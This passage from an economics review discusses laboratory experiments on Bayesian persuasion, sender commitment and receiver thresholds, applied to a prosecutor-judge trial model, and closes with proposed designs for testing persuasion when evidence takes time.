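Suppose judges rely only on the threat to ignore the prosecutor later. If the series of cases has a known end, she has no future trust to protect in the last case, so the threat fails there and then in each earlier case, just as it does in a slow trial with a known final hearing. Uncertainty about her type can prevent this, and so can an office that keeps a common record for all its prosecutors and has no last case of its own.

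## What laboratory experiments show about optimal signals and commitment

To reach the static optimum, the sender must recognize that a deliberately imperfect test serves her best, and the receiver must act on evidence that leaves him no better off than if he had ignored it. Several groups of economists have tested whether students playing for money behave this way.

### Binding the sender to her announcement

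Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, vary how firmly the sender is committed to a signalling rule. The receiver guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. He earns $2 if he is right, and the sender earns $2 whenever he guesses red. The game has the same structure as the trial with a prior of 1/3. A committed sender could earn the $2 two-thirds of the time by reporting "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones.

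The sender announces a rule for which message to send for each colour of ball. She then sees the ball and can secretly change the rule. The receiver's message comes from the announced rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the changed one. Lipnowski and colleagues' model of weak institutions works the same way. With these numbers, the sender should in theory gain nothing at 20% and get the full static optimum at 80%.

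In half of the treatments, the sender can send any message about any ball. In the other half, she can stay silent but can't misstate the colour. Under this restriction, more commitment should make her reveal less. A sender who can change her rule will always prove that a red ball is red, so receivers take silence to mean blue and learn the colour either way. Commitment lets her stay silent about all the red balls and half of the blue ones, which achieves the static optimum.

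The subjects were 384 New York University undergraduates. Each played one version for 25 paid rounds in a fixed role as sender or receiver, with partners randomly rematched between rounds. Fréchette and colleagues measure the sender's informativeness by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make. The correlation is 0 if her messages never change that guess, 0.5 at the static optimum and 1 under full disclosure. The averages below come from the last ten rounds.

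| Chance that the announced rule applies | Any message allowed: predicted | Observed | No false messages: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Raising commitment from 20% to 100% moved behaviour in the predicted direction under both rules, but produced only 68% of the predicted change when senders could say anything and 26% when they couldn't lie. The figures 0.32 and 0.34 are nearly equal, which fits the theory that a sender can make up for a modest chance of tampering. The experiment had no treatment between 20% and 80%, so it can't show whether the sender's payoff drops suddenly at 50%, as the theory predicts.

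The shortfall under full commitment arises partly because the measure does not count evidence too weak to change a Bayesian's guess. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average posterior for red balls with the average for blue ones. When fully committed senders could say anything, this gap was 0.30, slightly more than the predicted 0.25. Senders therefore gave about the predicted amount of information on average, but many gave too little or too much.

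### Senders who do not use their commitment

Most of the departures from the predictions came from the announced rules. When senders could say anything and the announced rule applied 80% of the time, the rules they announced had an average informativeness of 0.43. When they could change the rule after seeing the ball, average informativeness fell to 0.02, close to the predicted 0. Students could easily see when a lie would benefit them, but found it harder to see the value of ruling out lies in advance.

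Fréchette and colleagues sorted the strategies in this treatment into four groups:

| Typical behaviour | Share of strategies | Informativeness of the announced and changed rules combined |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a rule close to the optimal one, then lies when she can | 46% | 0.51 |
| Announces that she will always say "red", and does | 30% | 0.01 |
| Mostly avoids lying | 9% | 0.64 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.2 |

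They call the second group *commitment blind* because its members behave as if nothing could bind them. When senders could not lie, about a third of strategies revealed the colour in both stages, as a sender with no commitment should. Commitment blindness can therefore explain why fully committed senders revealed too little when they could say anything and too much when they could not lie. An aversion to lying can't explain both, since it would have made senders more informative when they could say anything.

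Generosity doesn't explain it either, because a sender who always says "red" gives the receiver no information and earns almost nothing herself. A better rule would have raised both payoffs. Fréchette and colleagues can't tell whether these students misunderstood the commitment, misjudged the receivers or planned the announcement around what they would do later. They also note that the announcement is the harder task, because it needs a plan for both colours.

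An extra treatment suggests that difficulty only partly explains why senders miss the optimal signal. In *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, Fréchette and colleagues (2022) cut the receiver's reward for correctly guessing red to 67 cents, which raises his threshold belief from 0.5 to 0.75. The sender's task is no harder, but she should now flag only a sixth of the blue balls instead of half. The gap between average posteriors rose from 0.30 to 0.42, whereas theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Many senders adjusted, but a sizeable group kept using tests that were now too weak to persuade a Bayesian receiver.

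### What receivers demand

Receivers in these experiments didn't switch sharply from blue to red at the threshold belief. In a simplified version with only two messages, they guessed red 57% of the time when the posterior was above 0.5 and 11% of the time when it was below.

Individual receivers were more consistent than these averages suggest. For 89% of them, a personal threshold accounted for more than four-fifths of their guesses, but only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the Bayesian one. Some required much stronger evidence, and others accepted much weaker evidence.

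Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the sender's best reply to these receivers, when any message is allowed, has an informativeness of 0.60. If she flags every red ball and leaves a share x of blue balls unflagged, her informativeness is √(x ÷ (3 − 2x)) and the posterior after a flag is 1 ÷ (3 − 2x). An informativeness of 0.60 means that x is about 0.63, so she should aim for a posterior of about 0.57 instead of 0.5. As in the theory, her payoff is highest somewhere between silence and full disclosure, but that maximum is lower than it would be with Bayesian receivers. Her payoff also falls more slowly around the maximum, so a sender who misses it loses less and has less reason to learn.

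If every judge in the original trial demanded the same higher belief, the prosecutor's best result would be 0.3 divided by that belief:

| Belief the judge demands | Innocent defendants flagged | Convictions | Increase in correct verdicts, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 35.1% | 54.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 28.6% | 50% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 14.3% | 40% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 33.3% | 26.7 |

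Differences between judges can hurt her more. Suppose a third of judges require a 0.5 probability of guilt to convict, a third require 0.6 and a third require 0.75, and she can't tell which kind she faces. With the textbook test, she then wins only 20% of cases, less than the 30% she would win with full disclosure. She does best with a test that satisfies even the most demanding judges, which wins her 40%.

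Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, use the trial's prior of 0.3 and report strong support for Kamenica and Gentzkow. In their one-sender treatment, 92 students at the University of Arizona played for 30 rounds. Senders, who wanted receivers to guess red, chose among a perfect detector, a detector that wrongly signals red for 20% of blue balls, and no detector. They picked the imperfect detector 66% of the time, and receivers followed its red signals 86% of the time. At the observed response rates, receivers guessed red in about 39% of rounds with the imperfect detector, compared with 30% with the perfect one.

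This shows that senders see the value of a noisy test, but not that receivers accept a test that is worth nothing to them. After a red signal from the imperfect detector, the posterior probability that the ball is red is 0.68. Following the detector's signals makes the receiver right 86% of the time, up from 70% if he always guesses blue. The zero-rent test, which flags 3/7 of blue balls and gives the receiver no gain over always guessing blue, wasn't available.

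A short menu also makes the sender's choice easier. *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen, 2017) also used a short menu. Wu and Ye report that Nguyen's senders eventually chose the predicted option more than 60% of the time, and her receivers eventually acted optimally more than 90% of the time.

### Mistakes or a sense of fairness

A receiver may not act on a weak signal because he misjudges the evidence or because he resents the sender. In a 2018 experiment, Au and Li largely ruled out misjudgment by having senders choose posteriors directly, so receivers didn't need to apply Bayes' rule. According to Wu and Ye, receivers still responded less than predicted. Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity, arguing that receivers see a sender who provides too little information as unkind and punish her by ignoring her advice.

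Punishing the sender costs the receiver least at the belief the static optimum gives him. If he believes red has probability b, refusing to guess red costs him an expected 2b − 1 times the prize. With a $2 prize, this is nothing at 0.5, 20 cents at 0.55 and 40 cents at 0.6. Even mild resentment could therefore stop him from guessing red after the optimal test, while he might still guess red after a slightly more informative one.

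Some of the behaviour that Fréchette and colleagues observed, however, looks more like errors of reasoning than punishment. A few receivers guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive and they had little reason to punish the sender. Receivers also took messages too literally. At posteriors above 0.5, they guessed red 62% of the time after a message labelled "red" but only 38% of the time after one labelled "blue".

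*Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compares persuasion with payment. In theory, paying a judge for convictions and persuading him can be worth the same to a prosecutor. In the experiment, senders did better with information than with money, and receivers appeared more demanding when the sender paid them. Receivers may mind an unequal split less when it comes from the design of a test.

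An experimenter could separate the explanations by having a computer choose the same tests as a human sender, and by showing the posterior to only half of the receivers. Resentment should matter less when a computer chooses the tests, and errors in updating should matter less when receivers can see the posterior. Receivers who still refused in both cases might dislike one kind of mistake more than the other.

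The small stakes make these motives hard to compare with those of a real judge. In Wu and Ye's experiment, a correct guess was worth 50 cents, so ignoring a red signal from the imperfect detector cost about 18 cents on average. A judge who lets a guilty person go to spite a prosecutor gives up much more, and one who convicts an innocent person has more to regret than a student who gets a colour wrong. Professionals also have years to learn what these students had to learn in an hour or two. But experience may not correct every mistake, since a typical sender in the experiment of Fréchette and colleagues kept to the same kind of strategy more than 80% of the time.

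### Evidence that takes time

No experiment seems to have directly tested persuasion when evidence takes time. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* lists five laboratory studies of Bayesian persuasion, all discussed above. None appears to both charge the receiver for listening and let him stop when he likes.

Wu and Ye's second treatment comes closest to testing persuasion with evidence that takes time, because its evidence arrives in two steps. After the first sender's signal, an opponent who wants a blue guess can choose her own detector. In theory, the first sender should reveal everything, since the opponent would otherwise exploit the noise. The imperfect detector's share of first choices fell by 18 percentage points, but it remained the most common. The receiver's rate of correct guesses rose from 86% to 93%, mostly because of the second sender's evidence. The receiver had to hear both signals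 and lost nothing by waiting, so the treatment doesn't show whether he would have chosen to wait for the second.

The main prediction to test, from Che and colleagues, is that a receiver who pays to listen should leave at once unless he expects the sender to continue past his threshold belief, and that the lowest workable target should rise with the listening cost. An experiment should record how often receivers leave immediately and at what belief senders stop, both when a sender's announced target binds her and when it doesn't. When it doesn't, the experiment should also test whether receivers keep waiting after she pauses.

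Such a test needs a large enough listening cost. In the trial, a monthly cost of 3.5% of the value of a correct verdict raises the lowest target only to 0.521, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.5 when most receivers' thresholds differ from the Bayesian one by more than five points. A cost of 10%, or 20 cents for a $2 prize, raises it to 0.581, which should be easier to detect, especially if the experimenter first measures each receiver's threshold in a one-shot game. The cost also has to be proportional to the amount of evidence in each round, because a fixed cost per round should make persuasion fail.

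A taste for fairness could change the prediction. Suppose a judge refuses to convict unless the probability of guilt is at least 0.6, because he thinks the prosecutor owes him a reasonable share of the benefit. An alibi search with that target improves his accuracy by 10 percentage points, and he loses only about 3 points by listening, at a cost of 3.5% a month. He would listen, and the prosecutor would have to continue to 0.6 even without commitment, because stopping earlier would lose her the case. But if he demands 0.6 because he especially dislikes convicting the innocent, evidence that only brings him to 0.6 is worth nothing to him, and he would still leave.

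A known final round would help distinguish the judge who dislikes wrongful convictions from the judge who insists on fairness. The standard model predicts that persuasion collapses when the final round is known, and it should also collapse with the first judge. It could survive with the second, because even in the last round the prosecutor would have to offer him something worth waiting for.
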